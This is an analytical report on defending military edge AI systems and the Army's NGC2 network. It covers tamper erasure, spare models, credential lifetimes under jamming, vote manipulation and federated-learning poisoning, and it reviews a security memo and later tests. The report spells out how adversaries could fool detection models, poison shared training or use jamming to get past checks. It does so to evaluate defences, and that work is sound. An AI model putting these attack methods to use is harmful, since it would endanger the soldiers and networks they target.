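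A tamper response erases a device's keys when someone opens the case. Its main drawback is false alarms, which a knock, heat or a careless repair can trigger. If each of a brigade's 500 devices had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per day, the brigade would lose the use of one device every two days on average, probably more often than it would lose one to the enemy.

Soldiers in Ukraine have reportedly used cruder methods. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* reports that Ukrainian engineers found explosive traps wired to satellite terminals on Russian drones. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* describes malware that could damage USB ports, block reprogramming or reveal the location of anyone reusing the drone. Its account relies on a video that appears to come from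 Russian sources. Explosives also endanger friendly soldiers who recover a failed drone. If the malware works as described, it is a reason to examine captured equipment only on isolated computers.

Headquarters can erase a lost device remotely if the command reaches it. An enemy can prevent this by switching the device off or shielding it from radio signals, and poor links already delay cancelling a lost device's credentials. Headquarters also cannot respond until somebody reports the loss. The Modern War Institute article recommends strict accountability for AI systems at the edge, which in practice means that units count drones and tablets as carefully as they count rifles.

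Automatic erasure needs no command, because the device erases itself after a set time out of contact. But it also erases friendly devices that lose their links for that long. Suppose the enemy captures two of a brigade's 500 tablets in a week, and 4 per cent of the rest go more than 12 hours without contact. A 12-hour limit would erase the two captured tablets and about 20 friendly ones. An enemy that knew the limit could also erase a company's maps by jamming its links for 13 hours.

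A timer that restarts whenever a soldier logs in would avoid erasing most of those 20 tablets, because a soldier can log in without a network. Designers can also set a tablet to erase its network credentials before its map and target-recognition model, which a cut-off platoon needs more. The platoon would then need new credentials to rejoin the network.

Storing less data on a device limits what an enemy gains, however the device is captured. A company's tablet might hold only a map of the company's own area and the last day's messages. However, armies put AI at the edge partly so that it works when links fail, and a planning aid with only that map cannot help with anything outside the area. Training the model to do less may reduce the device's usefulness less. A drone used to find trucks does not need a model that also recognises a secret weapon, and leaving the weapon out of the training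 data keeps the army's interest in it hidden if the drone is lost.

Side-channel protection is a more specialised measure. As the 2021 review describes, designers can make a calculation take the same time whatever the data, so that its timing does not reveal the data. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) concerns adding protection to existing edge AI chips. Such measures generally require extra time or energy, and small drones have little of either. They make sense only after an army has encrypted the model files, since a thief who can read a model directly has no need to measure the chip.

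### Holding spare models back

RAND also considered how an army could recover after an enemy stole a model. The army would split its training data into several parts, train a separate model on each, field one and keep the rest in reserve. After a theft, it would switch to a model the enemy had never seen, turning a white-box attack into a black-box one.

In RAND's test, splitting the training data between models weakened each one. A classifier trained on all the data kept 18 per cent accuracy under a black-box attack, while classifiers trained on a third of it kept 10 to 12 per cent. When the attacker had stolen the full classifier, its accuracy fell to 8 per cent. Switching to a spare trained on a third of the data was therefore 2 to 4 points better than continuing with the stolen model, but an army using one of these classifiers before any theft would have been 6 to 8 points worse off than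 with the full one.

These figures give a rough estimate of when spares would be worthwhile. If *p* is the chance that the enemy has the full model, that model's average accuracy under attack is 18 − 10*p* per cent. This falls below 11 per cent, the middle of the spares' range, only when *p* exceeds 0.7. The estimate assumes that the army replaces a stolen model immediately, and it ignores any accuracy lost by using smaller models when there is no attack. RAND also thought that spares might be advisable only when a white-box attack was very likely.

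An army might do better by training each spare model on all the data but with a different design. RAND did not test this as a defence, but its classifier was still 16 per cent accurate when the attacker had the right data and the wrong design. The spares would still share some weaknesses because they would be trained on the same pictures.

RAND also suggested scrambling each image in a secret way before the model processes it. Shuffling the pixels made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but also caused a 20 per cent drop in accuracy. Capture would probably undermine this defence too, since the device has to store the scrambling method.

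A spare model also has to reach every device that ran the stolen one. Storing it on those devices in advance would make the change quick, but the enemy would capture the spare along with the original. If headquarters sent it later, a 100-megabyte model would take more than two hours to reach one device over a link of 100 kilobits a second, even if the link never dropped.

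## Operating with poor or no connections

When a link drops, forward devices have to wait for spare models, warnings, repairs and updates on which other devices to trust. Armed forces call this problem DDIL, short for denied, degraded, intermittent or limited communications. Jamming can cause it, but so can hills, heat, overloaded radios or a commander's order for radio silence.

Daniels advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations, and sees AI as part of the solution. Software on a drone can keep following a target after the drone loses contact with its operator, and planning tools can help staff make sense of incomplete information. In both cases, the model keeps working when few people can check it.

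### Lost links at Project Convergence

The Army's July 2026 trial of NGC2 gives some idea of how links hold up in the field. According to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, about 10,000 participants tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations over ten days, and the 4th Infantry Division fought a dedicated opposing force in the desert heat. Quinn's *Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign* (2026) reports that NGC2 can communicate through private 5G, satellite and ground-based networks.

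Even with these alternatives, connectivity problems temporarily cut off some soldiers' access to parts of the platform, Axios reports. DefenseScoop, which watched the exercise for four days, found that soldiers liked seeing everyone's location in real time, but that some applications did not display all the data they needed. DefenseScoop also reported the overheating equipment and iced T-shirts.

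Neither outlet blames the lost connections on jamming, so the trial is better evidence about ordinary reliability than about resistance to attack. Ordinary failures can still help an attacker, because a soldier whose tablet loses its connection several times a day in the heat has little reason to suspect the enemy when it happens again.

Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use the tablets. A whiteboard would also be useful during an attack, since nobody can alter it over a network. However, it goes out of date quickly, and a soldier who copies a false position from the tablet repeats the error on the board. The board may be most useful for checking the tablet, because a platoon that has jumped two kilometres on the tablet since the last copy will stand out.

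After the exercise, Major General Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, 2026). In September III Armored Corps became the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 under a consolidated fielding process (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). A unit that retires its old network has one fewer system to fall back on.

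### What stops when the link drops

A device without a link loses several protections at once, but some losses matter sooner than others:

| What stops arriving | What the enemy can exploit | When it starts to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | The map shows units where they were hours ago | Within minutes or hours |
| Second opinions | No other sensor, analyst or larger model can contradict a false detection | At the next false detection |
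| Central monitoring | Headquarters cannot see the device behaving oddly | As soon as someone tampers with it |
| Revocation notices, which cancel the credentials of lost or suspect devices | A captured tablet can still log in to this device | When the enemy captures a tablet |
| Model updates | A pattern that the army has learned to defeat still works here | When the army issues an update |
| Security patches | A known software flaw stays open | When the army issues a patch |

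Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare attacks on AI to the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War. Each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment, and the faster side gained an advantage. An army had to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue something better. For AI, RAND allows days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to send it out and weeks to train people.

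An outage may do more harm before a fix exists than after. Suppose engineers need two weeks to develop a fix and five hours to send it. A unit that is offline for one extra day after the fix is ready gets it 7 per cent later. But if the only unit that has seen the enemy's new camouflage has no link, the engineers do not receive its video and cannot start developing the fix.

Intermittent links also slow large transfers. The 100-megabyte model described earlier takes about 133 minutes to send at 100 kilobits a second. If the link works for ten minutes in every hour, the transfer takes more than 13 hours. If the software has to start over after each break, the transfer never finishes.

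A written warning is much smaller to send than a model, and it may sometimes be enough. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated teams of drones whose language models decided which approaching objects to chase. When pictures of drones built from stuffed birds replaced those of the hostile drones, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the intruders from pursuit in 59 to 61 per cent of its decisions, up from between 1 and 16 per cent. Adding one sentence to its instructions, warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds, cut this to between 0 and 25 per cent.

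The sentence helped a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, much less. One team using this model still ignored 42 per cent of the disguised intruders, and another gave 56 per cent of them low priority. The researchers ran each team only five times, so these figures are rough. If they hold more widely, forward units with small models would be the least able to use a warning, although they would be the easiest to warn.

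Two of Daniels's recommendations would help with the slower parts of RAND's timetable. Faster feedback between troops and companies would let engineers learn of problems sooner. Professional military education could give soldiers some of the training before an attack, so that they have "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Daniels draws on the experience of Tesla and John Deere, but their customers can usually send data back and receive updates, which a jammed unit cannot.

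Daniels also wants the Pentagon to clarify who holds authority over an AI system at each stage of its life. This matters most to a unit that distrusts its model and can't contact headquarters. If only headquarters may switch the model off, the unit has to keep using it or break the rules.

### How jamming can help a deception

An enemy can choose when to cause an outage. Suppose it has been hiding vehicles from a brigade's detection model, and the army issues a retrained version. The enemy could jam one battalion's links before the update arrives, keeping that battalion on the old model, and then move its vehicles through the battalion's area.

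Jamming can also cut off data from the sensor that would expose a deception. In the earlier example, adding a thermal camera cut a printed patch's success rate from 70 to 49 per cent. If the thermal camera is on a second drone, jamming the link between the drones returns the success rate to 70 per cent.

Designers can prepare drones to work without a link, but an enemy may be able to exploit those preparations. In a collection from the Modern War Institute (2025), Matthew Corbett suggests that a jammed drone should fall back on tasks that its unit set before launch. It would fly to a list of areas in order and search each one for listed targets. If it found a target, it would work out the grid reference, then fly back towards the place where it lost contact until it could send a report. People would still decide whether to fire.

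This would make jamming less effective against the drone. But an enemy that had captured a similar drone and read its list could put decoys in the listed areas and jam the next drone as it approached. Nobody would be watching the video, and the operator would later receive a target type and a position that the drone had estimated without satellite navigation. Sending a saved picture with the report would let the operator check the detection, if the link could carry it.

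Jamming also has drawbacks for the enemy. A strong transmitter gives away its position, and soldiers who know they have lost their link may trust the map less. Indiscriminate jamming would also block any false reports the enemy was sending from a captured tablet. An enemy trying to deceive a unit would do best to jam its long-range link to headquarters and leave its short-range radios working.

### How long a stolen login lasts

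Credentials, the digital keys with which a device proves its identity, normally expire after a set time. They give a captured device access until they expire or until a revocation notice arrives, whichever is sooner:

**Exposure = the smaller of L and (D + R)**

*L* is the credential's remaining life, *D* is the time before someone reports the loss, and *R* is the time the revocation notice takes to arrive. Suppose a company takes one hour to report a missing tablet, the notice takes 12 hours to reach the other devices, and the credential has 24 hours left. The enemy can use the tablet for 13 hours. If credentials last only four hours, the exposure falls to four hours at most, but an uncompromised unit that stays offline longer than that is also locked out.

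The best credential lifetime depends on how long outages last. The table below is based on the assumption that half of the outages under way at any time end within three hours. Devices renew their credentials constantly while they have a link, so their credentials have a full lifetime left when an outage begins.

| Credential's lifetime | Exposure if revocation takes 13 hours | Exposure if jamming blocks revocation | Friendly tablets locked out, per 100 that lose their link |
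|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 40 |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 |
| 24 hours | 13 hours | 24 hours | Fewer than 1 |
| 72 hours | 13 hours | 72 hours | None |

If revocation works, extending a credential's lifetime from 12 to 24 hours adds only one hour of exposure and avoids nearly all the lockouts. The shorter lifetime becomes much more valuable if the enemy can block revocation notices. An army that expects heavy jamming therefore has a reason to choose short lifetimes, but short lifetimes also lock out the largest number of friendly units when jamming is heavy.

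The formula also doesn't account for devices receiving the revocation notice at different times. Each device keeps accepting the stolen credential until the notice reaches it. If headquarters hears within an hour but a company in a valley hears after two days, the enemy can take the tablet to the valley and use it there. Expiry can also fail, because it relies on the clock of the device that checks the credential. If that clock follows satellite navigation signals, a spoofed signal could turn it back and make an expired credential valid again.

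An army can reduce the trade-off by issuing two credentials. One might last three days but work only within the company, so that a cut-off platoon can still talk to its neighbours. The other might last four hours and give access to the division's map. An enemy with the captured tablet would then lose the most valuable access first.

### Outvoting the other nodes

A group of nodes can protect itself against false reports, even those sent with a valid credential, by accepting a sighting only if most of its members agree. If the enemy controls two nodes out of nine and the other seven can see the area in question, the group rejects the false report by seven votes to two.

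An enemy that controls two nodes can reverse the result by jamming, without compromising a third. If the jamming leaves those two nodes connected to only one honest node, the false report wins by two votes to one. The honest node then shows its user a sighting that most of the group appears to have confirmed.

The enemy has to isolate the right node. If jamming cut off three of the nine nodes at random, the group would include both compromised nodes in only 7 of 84 possible combinations, or about 8 per cent of the time. But an enemy with two captured tablets can carry them close to the platoon it wants to deceive and jam the links around them.

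The software can prevent this by counting votes against the full membership. A report would need five votes out of nine, however many nodes were in contact, so three isolated nodes could not accept any report, true or false. If jamming split the nine nodes into groups of four, four and one, no group could accept a report. The rule trades a risk of deception for a risk of stoppage, which may be better for a decision to fire but worse for a warning of an attack. A tablet could still show the warning, with a note that only three of nine nodes had voted.

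### Training a model together

Devices can train a model together through *federated learning*. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them and returns an improved model. Sending changes instead of raw video saves bandwidth and keeps sensitive data on the device, but a compromised device can send changes designed to spoil the shared model.

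The simplest way to combine changes is to average them. Suppose seven honest devices propose changes of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 to one of the model's parameters, and two compromised devices each propose −20. The average is −3.7, so the two compromised devices have reversed the direction of the change. The median, or middle value, is 0.9, close to the 1.0 that the honest devices would have reached alone.

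Engineers call methods like the median *robust aggregation*. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) presents one such method, FedTether, designed for networks of varied edge devices. Under the strongest attacks in its tests, plain averaging left the model with accuracy close to random guessing. FedTether was the only method that withstood every type of attack tested.

These methods can tolerate only a limited number of compromised members. A median fails once the attacker supplies half the values. Krum, a rule that picks the change most similar to its neighbours, withstands *f* compromised members only if the group has more than 2*f* + 2 members. With Krum, a group of nine can therefore tolerate up to three compromised devices, while a group of four or fewer cannot tolerate any. In the isolated group of three, the two compromised devices also control the median, which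 becomes −20.

An attacker who stays below the limit can still influence the shared model. If the two compromised devices proposed 0.7 instead of −20, the median would still be 0.9, but neither device would look unusual, and they could repeat this in every round of training. A stricter filter might catch them, but it could also reject an honest company whose changes look odd because it is fighting in a forest while the others are in open country. Those changes may be the most useful ones for the shared model.

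Military proposals have begun to include such defences. *EdgeAgentX* (Ray, 2025) describes a system in which radios, vehicles and drones learn together how to route messages. The simulation had 20 mobile nodes spread across 25 square kilometres. A server at a command post filtered out suspicious changes sent by the nodes and combined the rest. Training also exposed the nodes to jamming and altered inputs. In one test, 10 per cent of the nodes sent poisoned changes during training, and an adversary jammed part of the network once the trained system was running. Performance fell by about 5 per cent with the defences and about 20 per cent without them.

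Two bad nodes out of 20 is far below the limit. The test also combined poisoning with jamming, so it does not show how much each defence contributed. Ray did not test whether jamming could change which nodes took part in training. If jamming silenced 16 of the 18 honest nodes, the two bad ones would make up half of those left. The system has not yet run on real radios, and it routes messages, so its results may not carry over to a model that detects tanks.

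Ray also proposes to save bandwidth by sending changes first to a battalion-level server, which forwards one combined change. This could make poisoning easier. If 25 nodes sent their changes to one server that used the median, an attacker would need to control 13 of them. If five battalions of five nodes each took a median, and a central server took the median of those five results, the attacker would need only nine nodes, three in each of three battalions.

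Companies already design such systems to keep working when some devices drop out. Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the Swedish company Scaleout, said in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* that devices can move to another server and that training can continue with those still reachable. This keeps the system available, but an enemy that can choose which devices stay reachable can increase the share of participating devices it controls.

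In a partial safeguard that Hellander also described, a new model can run beside the current one without affecting operations until an operator approves it, and a device that loses its link keeps its last approved model. An army could go further and pause joint training whenever too few members take part. That delay would usually do little harm because the old model still works, whereas waiting for more votes on whether there are tanks at a ford could lose a battle.

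### Small errors across a team

An enemy might send false reports that are too small to be rejected. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that small disturbances can build up across a team of autonomous machines until the team stops working together, even though no single machine has failed. Designers often assume that errors from noise and lost messages are random and will average out, but an enemy can choose errors that all push the same way and time them for when the team is dividing up or handing over tasks.

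For example, suppose three drones are searching a wood in strips. While they are deciding which drone takes which strip next, the enemy delays one drone's message by a few seconds. As a result, two drones take the middle strip and none takes the eastern one. Each drone has followed its instructions and reports no fault. If the drones learn from the result, they may record the eastern strip as empty and search it less often afterwards.

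Imani and Lan present this as a position paper, without an experiment. Some of their argument can be compared with the main results from Ullah and colleagues, who tested three ways of organising four defending drones against two or four intruders. In one team, a single drone's language model gave orders to all four. In another, the drones bid for tasks and an automatic auction settled who took each one. In the third, each drone chose for itself. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often an intruder got through within 40 seconds, compared with a perfect network:

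| Network problem | Central commander | Auction | Independent drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 | 0 | +8 |
| One drone reports false positions | +12 | +5 | +3 |
| Short radio range | +18 | −2 | +12 |

With the short radio range, the commander's drones received only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed their tasks, while drones in the auction team could still act on their own bids. Each figure comes from 60 simulated battles, and only the 18-point rise is statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. The commander also hardly ever sent a drone to look for intruders, a weakness unrelated to the network.

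The auction team showed the kind of confusion that Imani and Lan describe. On a perfect network, no two of its drones had the same task in any of 2,035 checks. With the short range, some drones shared a task in 27 per cent of checks. Yet intruders got through no more often, so duplicated work did not lead to the sudden collapse they expect. However, nobody was timing the disruptions to do the most damage.

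How well the team handled false reports depended heavily on the model. With one drone sending false positions, intruders got past the commander team in 22 of 60 battles when the team used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and in 4 of 60 when it used GPT-6.1 Sol. But the simulation interfered only with messages between drones. Every drone could always reach its language model, which a jammed unit might not be able to do. The researchers also paused the battle while GPT-6.1 Sol answered, which typically took 5.7 seconds.

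Ullah and colleagues tested false reports and short radio range separately, so their results do not show what happens when an enemy combines them, as in the voting example. The auction also assigns tasks without checking whether a reported intruder exists.

### The protection that isolation gives

Losing a link can also protect a unit. A remote attacker cannot break into a tablet that has no connection, and malware already on the tablet cannot send out stolen files or spread to other units. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia had this protection because they had no link to an operator. Commanders can also isolate systems deliberately for the same reason. Axios reports that during recent testing of NGC2, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators determined whether it had been compromised.

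Some attacks still work against an isolated unit. A painted vehicle can fool a camera that has no radio link, and malware already on a device can lie dormant until the connection returns. Nearby attackers may still reach a unit whose short-range radios are on.

The benefits and drawbacks of disconnection can be compared using the earlier formula, A × M × (H × T + P). With the earlier figures and 30 points of harm passed on to other units, a connected company's expected harm is 1.68 points. Suppose the company loses its links for two days. The chance of access (*A*) falls from 10 to 6 per cent because remote attacks no longer reach it. The chance that manipulation succeeds (*M*) rises from 40 to 60 per cent because the company has an older model and fewer sources. A false picture lasts 48 hours instead of 12, but no harm spreads to other units. The expected harm is 1.73 points, almost the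 same as before.

The result changes when the company reconnects. In the systems Hellander describes, a cut-off device stores its detections and sends them once it has a link. If the false detections cause the full 30 points of harm elsewhere, the expected harm rises to 2.81 points. If checks on the stored reports prevented 94 per cent of that harm, the expected harm would be 1.79 points. These inputs are invented, like the earlier ones, but the results suggest that much of the benefit of isolation depends on how a unit rejoins the network.

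The data layer should record both when a sensor detected something and when the report arrived. Otherwise, a tank that a drone spotted nine hours ago could appear on the map as a new sighting. A device that reconnects should receive revocation notices before it exchanges anything else, so that it stops trusting captured tablets. These notices are small enough to send first even on a poor link. A list of 50 cancelled credentials, at 32 bytes each, takes about an eighth of a second to send at 100 kilobits a second.

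## How armies have tried to secure these systems

Cancelling a captured tablet's credentials works best if the system also restricts what each credential gives access to and records what its holder does. In September 2025 a US Army official warned that the NGC2 prototype did neither.

### The memo of September 2025

The official was Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer who had to judge whether the prototype was safe enough to operate. In a memo dated 5 September, Chiulli called for the Army to treat it as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access that nobody would detect. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, a Reuters report, describes three main faults:

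| Fault | What Chiulli found | What it could give an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| No control over access | Any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance or job | One stolen login opens the whole store |
| No record of activity | The system did not log what users did | Staff cannot trace what an intruder read or misused |
| No check on software | The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed | A flaw in one application may offer a way into the platform |

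One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 possible flaws still to be assessed. At half an hour each, assessing 600 of them would take one analyst about seven and a half working weeks, or a team of five about a week and a half.

Chiulli blamed haste for part of the problem. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a passage about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight. Anduril, the defence company that led the work, had boasted of a working prototype eight weeks after winning the $100 million contract. It also reported that soldiers at Fort Carson had fired 26 live artillery missions with the new software, in seconds, while crews on the old system struggled with delays. These results do not contradict the memo, because a system's speed for friendly users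 does not show how well it keeps others out.

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, which supplied part of the software, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* quotes a written statement from Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, who described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities.

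Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, took the Army's response to mean that the problems were over. But a day later Garciga told Reuters that the companies had fixed many issues within days or weeks and that one application probably still had vulnerabilities. A programmer can often correct a coding error in an afternoon, but giving thousands of users different permissions requires deciding what each of them needs to see. None of the replies explains how far the Army had got with this part of the memo by October.

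### Ordinary faults in an AI system

All three faults are familiar from ordinary computer networks, and an intruder could exploit them without knowing anything about neural networks. RAND's objection to digital attacks on images also applies here, because an enemy already inside the network has easier ways to do harm.

The access fault also grows with the size of the network. Suppose each of an army's 2,500 field devices has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being captured while still logged in during an operation. The chance that the enemy gets at least one is about 92 per cent. If every device gives access to all the army's data, the enemy will probably get all of it. Restricting each device to its own company's data would reduce the expected loss to the data of two or three companies.

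Several defences for AI depend on these basic controls. A provenance label is useless if the system cannot identify who entered a report. If staff learn that the enemy held a tablet for 13 hours but have no log, they cannot separate the enemy's false reports from the unit's true ones, so they must either discard every report from the tablet or keep some false ones.

AI can also make poor access control more harmful. An intruder who can open every file still has to find the important ones, and a chatbot that searches the whole store could do that in seconds. A chatbot should therefore search only the files that the person asking is allowed to see, which requires the system to have a record of each user's permissions.

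The memo strengthens the case for protecting logins before buying specialised defences for each model, and adds permissions and logs to what should be protected first. None of these controls stops a decoy from fooling a camera or a captured document from carrying a hidden instruction, because the false input arrives through a soldier or sensor that is working normally.

### What the Army changed

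Officials told Axios at Fort Irwin that by July 2026 the Army was checking applications before and after installing them. Joe Welch said every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. The Army also turns away companies that cannot meet its security requirements.

A code scan automatically searches for known kinds of programming mistakes. It suits an ordinary mapping application better than an AI model, which is mostly a very large file of numbers. A scan might find malicious code attached to that file, but a backdoor planted through poisoned training data is spread across the numbers and would look normal.

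Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees Army networks, said that security teams keep scanning software while it is in use. Major General Ellis said that building the whole system first and then taking it apart for security checks "would take forever". Army Cyber Command has also spent a year assessing the system's defences alongside its field tests and has passed its findings to the developers. The Army described this process to reporters but did not tell them how many flaws had been found or were still open.

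The automatic quarantine of a suspect application in 2026 suggests that the Army can now see some of what its software is doing. Isolating an application quickly limits how long a compromise can do harm. But an enemy who can make the artillery application behave oddly might get the Army's own software to switch it off.

False alarms would have the same effect without any enemy action. If each of 40 applications had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistaken quarantine each day, a division would lose an application about every 25 days. That may be tolerable for a supply tracker. For an application that passes fire missions, it might be better to block its access to other applications but let it finish its current work, with a person confirming each mission by voice.

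Ellis said that an early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the companies to change the login, and soldiers can now log in once while other security controls run in the background.

Letting soldiers log in only once removes a strong temptation to share passwords or leave tablets unlocked. But a soldier may then be captured with a session still open. The background controls have to compensate, perhaps by requiring the password again when a tablet moves away from the rest of its platoon or is used to open something its user has never needed.

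### Tests under light load

GAO's August 2026 report gives the best independent account of how the Army tested NGC2, though much of it relays the Army's own findings. The 4th Infantry Division held smaller exercises from August 2025, then a division-level exercise in May 2026 and the large desert trial in July. The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote detailed reports on several of these events.

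Its report on an exercise in January and February 2026 found that the transport layer, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity", was resilient and effective. That qualification matters because a lightly loaded network can lose capacity to jamming and still carry all its traffic. Jamming that halved a network's capacity would leave enough if the exercise used 40 per cent of the original capacity, but would stop more than a third of the traffic if it used 80 per cent.

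The command also said that later tests should examine how the data layer and the cloud work together under simulated DDIL conditions, review the system's vulnerabilities, and assess how well it could survive new threats. When the command wrote its report, the Army had not yet done these tests, which are directly relevant to the problems of stale data and late revocation notices.

Later exercises may have filled part of the gap. In May, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), Anduril ran the system on more than 160 edge computers and 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attack. The article does not describe the attacks or report how many succeeded. Outsiders can infer little about how well the system resists attack, because the simulated attacks may have been mild.

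GAO also reports that the Army rated the Anduril prototype and a rival from Lockheed Martin as having low technical risk. If that rating measured whether the companies could build the product, it is compatible with Chiulli's "very high risk" a few weeks later. GAO recommended a detailed fielding schedule and an estimate of lifetime cost, neither of which Congress could use to judge whether the system is secure. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations.

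### Fielding while the work continues

The Army settled on a single data layer in June 2026 without waiting for all of these results, choosing Anduril to lead the work with Palantir as a partner. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, which had built a separate version for the 25th Infantry Division, will help that division adopt Anduril's. In September the Army gave Anduril a contract worth $162.8 million, which could grow to $1.8 billion over five years.

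With a single data layer, engineers have one product to examine and can send the same repair to every unit, but every unit also shares any flaw in it. When there were two versions, an enemy who had found a way into the 4th Infantry Division's data would have had to start again to get into the 25th's.

Units are receiving the layers at different times. III Armored Corps began receiving NGC2 equipment in September, but Lawrence reports that this covers only the transport and infrastructure layers, which replace a network the Army had been fielding since 2004. The data and application layers, where most of the AI runs, will come later. The corps therefore has little immediate exposure to attacks on AI, and the Army has some time to finish testing before those layers arrive.

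I Corps is to receive all four layers, starting with software in October. Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps* reports that Anduril expects to finish there by the end of 2027 and says there is no fixed plan for the divisions that follow. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, hopes to finish three months earlier, by the end of fiscal year 2027, but told reporters that the pace depends on resources outside his control. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, adds that Congress had not yet settled the funding.

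Legislators have tried to use funding to get more evidence. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the defence bill then before Congress would withhold half of NGC2's development funds until the Army Secretary submitted a report on the system. But delay would leave units with older equipment, which GAO describes as less mobile and less able to survive.

### Zero trust when the link drops

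*Zero trust* is a security design that checks every user, device and request instead of trusting any of them because of where they are in the network. It directly addresses the memo's first two faults, since a system that checks every request can refuse it and record it. Gary Buchanan, a security chief at the US agency for satellite mapping and imagery, described zero trust as a return to "need-to-know" combined with the assumption that an intruder is already inside. He also warned in MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts* that it "brings a cost".

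The Army's plans for its data make such checks more important. Rey said in GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* that the Army intends to gather data from many separate stores into one place, protect it there and run AI on it.

The Pentagon has set fiscal year 2027 as the deadline for zero trust on its ordinary computer networks. But it aims to start the rollout in 2030 for weapons, tactical platforms and *operational technology* (computers that control physical equipment), according to UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*. In February 2026 the department was still planning its guidance for weapon systems.

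Old equipment explains some of the delay. A Coast Guard official quoted by UA.News said that certifying a gun system takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require cutting into a ship's hull. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) describes defence leaders still working on such hardware in December. In April, US agencies published a joint guide on adapting zero trust to operational technology. It recommends dividing a network into zones with controlled paths between them, according to *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* (Jamison, 2026).

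A jammed NGC2 tablet can't reach the server that usually checks who the user is and what they may do, a problem that office computers rarely have. If the tablet then refuses every request, the platoon loses its map, but if it accepts every request, the enemy can switch off the protection by jamming the link.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because requests differ in what they need:

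| Request | Where the data or equipment is | What can check the request without a long-range link |
|---|---|---|
| View the company's map | On the tablet | The tablet, using permissions it stored earlier |
| Send a sighting to the next platoon | On nearby nodes | A computer in the company commander's vehicle |
| Search the division's plans | On the division's servers | Nothing, but the request could not reach the plans anyway |
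| Ask for artillery fire | With the guns | The guns' own computer and the person who approves the mission |

Only local requests have to work offline, and a local device can check those. A platoon that is cut off has already lost access to the division's plans, so strict central checks on those plans do not restrict it further. The weak point is the company's computer, which holds permissions for everyone nearby and can be captured by the enemy. It should therefore hold permissions only for its own company, and the division should be able to cancel them all at once.

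### Ukrainian and Russian choices

Ukraine's Delta has the limits on each user's access that Chiulli found missing from the NGC2 prototype.

Russia instead relied on isolation for its Molniya drones, which protected its network but not the unencrypted model on board. An army that relies on a connected system like NGC2 cannot copy this approach, but it could apply the same idea to its cheapest drones by giving them no credentials worth stealing.

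### Defenders beside the brigade or far away

Armies also need people to read the logs. In 2018 the Army tried two ways of defending a brigade's network during exercises at Fort Irwin. In earlier rotations the defenders deployed with the brigade. *Is it better to defend the Army's network in the field* (Pomerleau, 2018) describes a later rotation in which they worked from a distant base and coordinated with the brigade through a single planner on its staff. The brigade put sensors on its network so the defenders could monitor it.

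Matt Funk, who planned the exercise, said that working remotely was going "very well", gave the brigade fewer people to feed and move, and let it call on more experts. The experts were also safer and could have helped several brigades in a week. However, remote work depends on the communications link that a capable enemy would attack first, and the account does not mention whether anyone jammed it.

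Bandwidth also limits monitoring. If each of a brigade's 500 devices produced one megabyte of logs a day, sending them all at 100 kilobits a second would take about 11 hours. Software in the brigade would have to send only the suspicious events and store the rest in case the defenders asked for them. An intruder who knew how the software flagged events could try to avoid being flagged.

The 2018 compromise still looks sensible for AI systems, with one change. The person who stays with the brigade should have the authority to isolate an application or switch off a model without asking the distant team. Standard equipment would also help, since remote defenders work faster on a network they already know. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Pentagon's network agency, made a similar argument for the whole department in November 2026. He told Harper that the department could not move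 fast enough without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

### Fast release or prior approval

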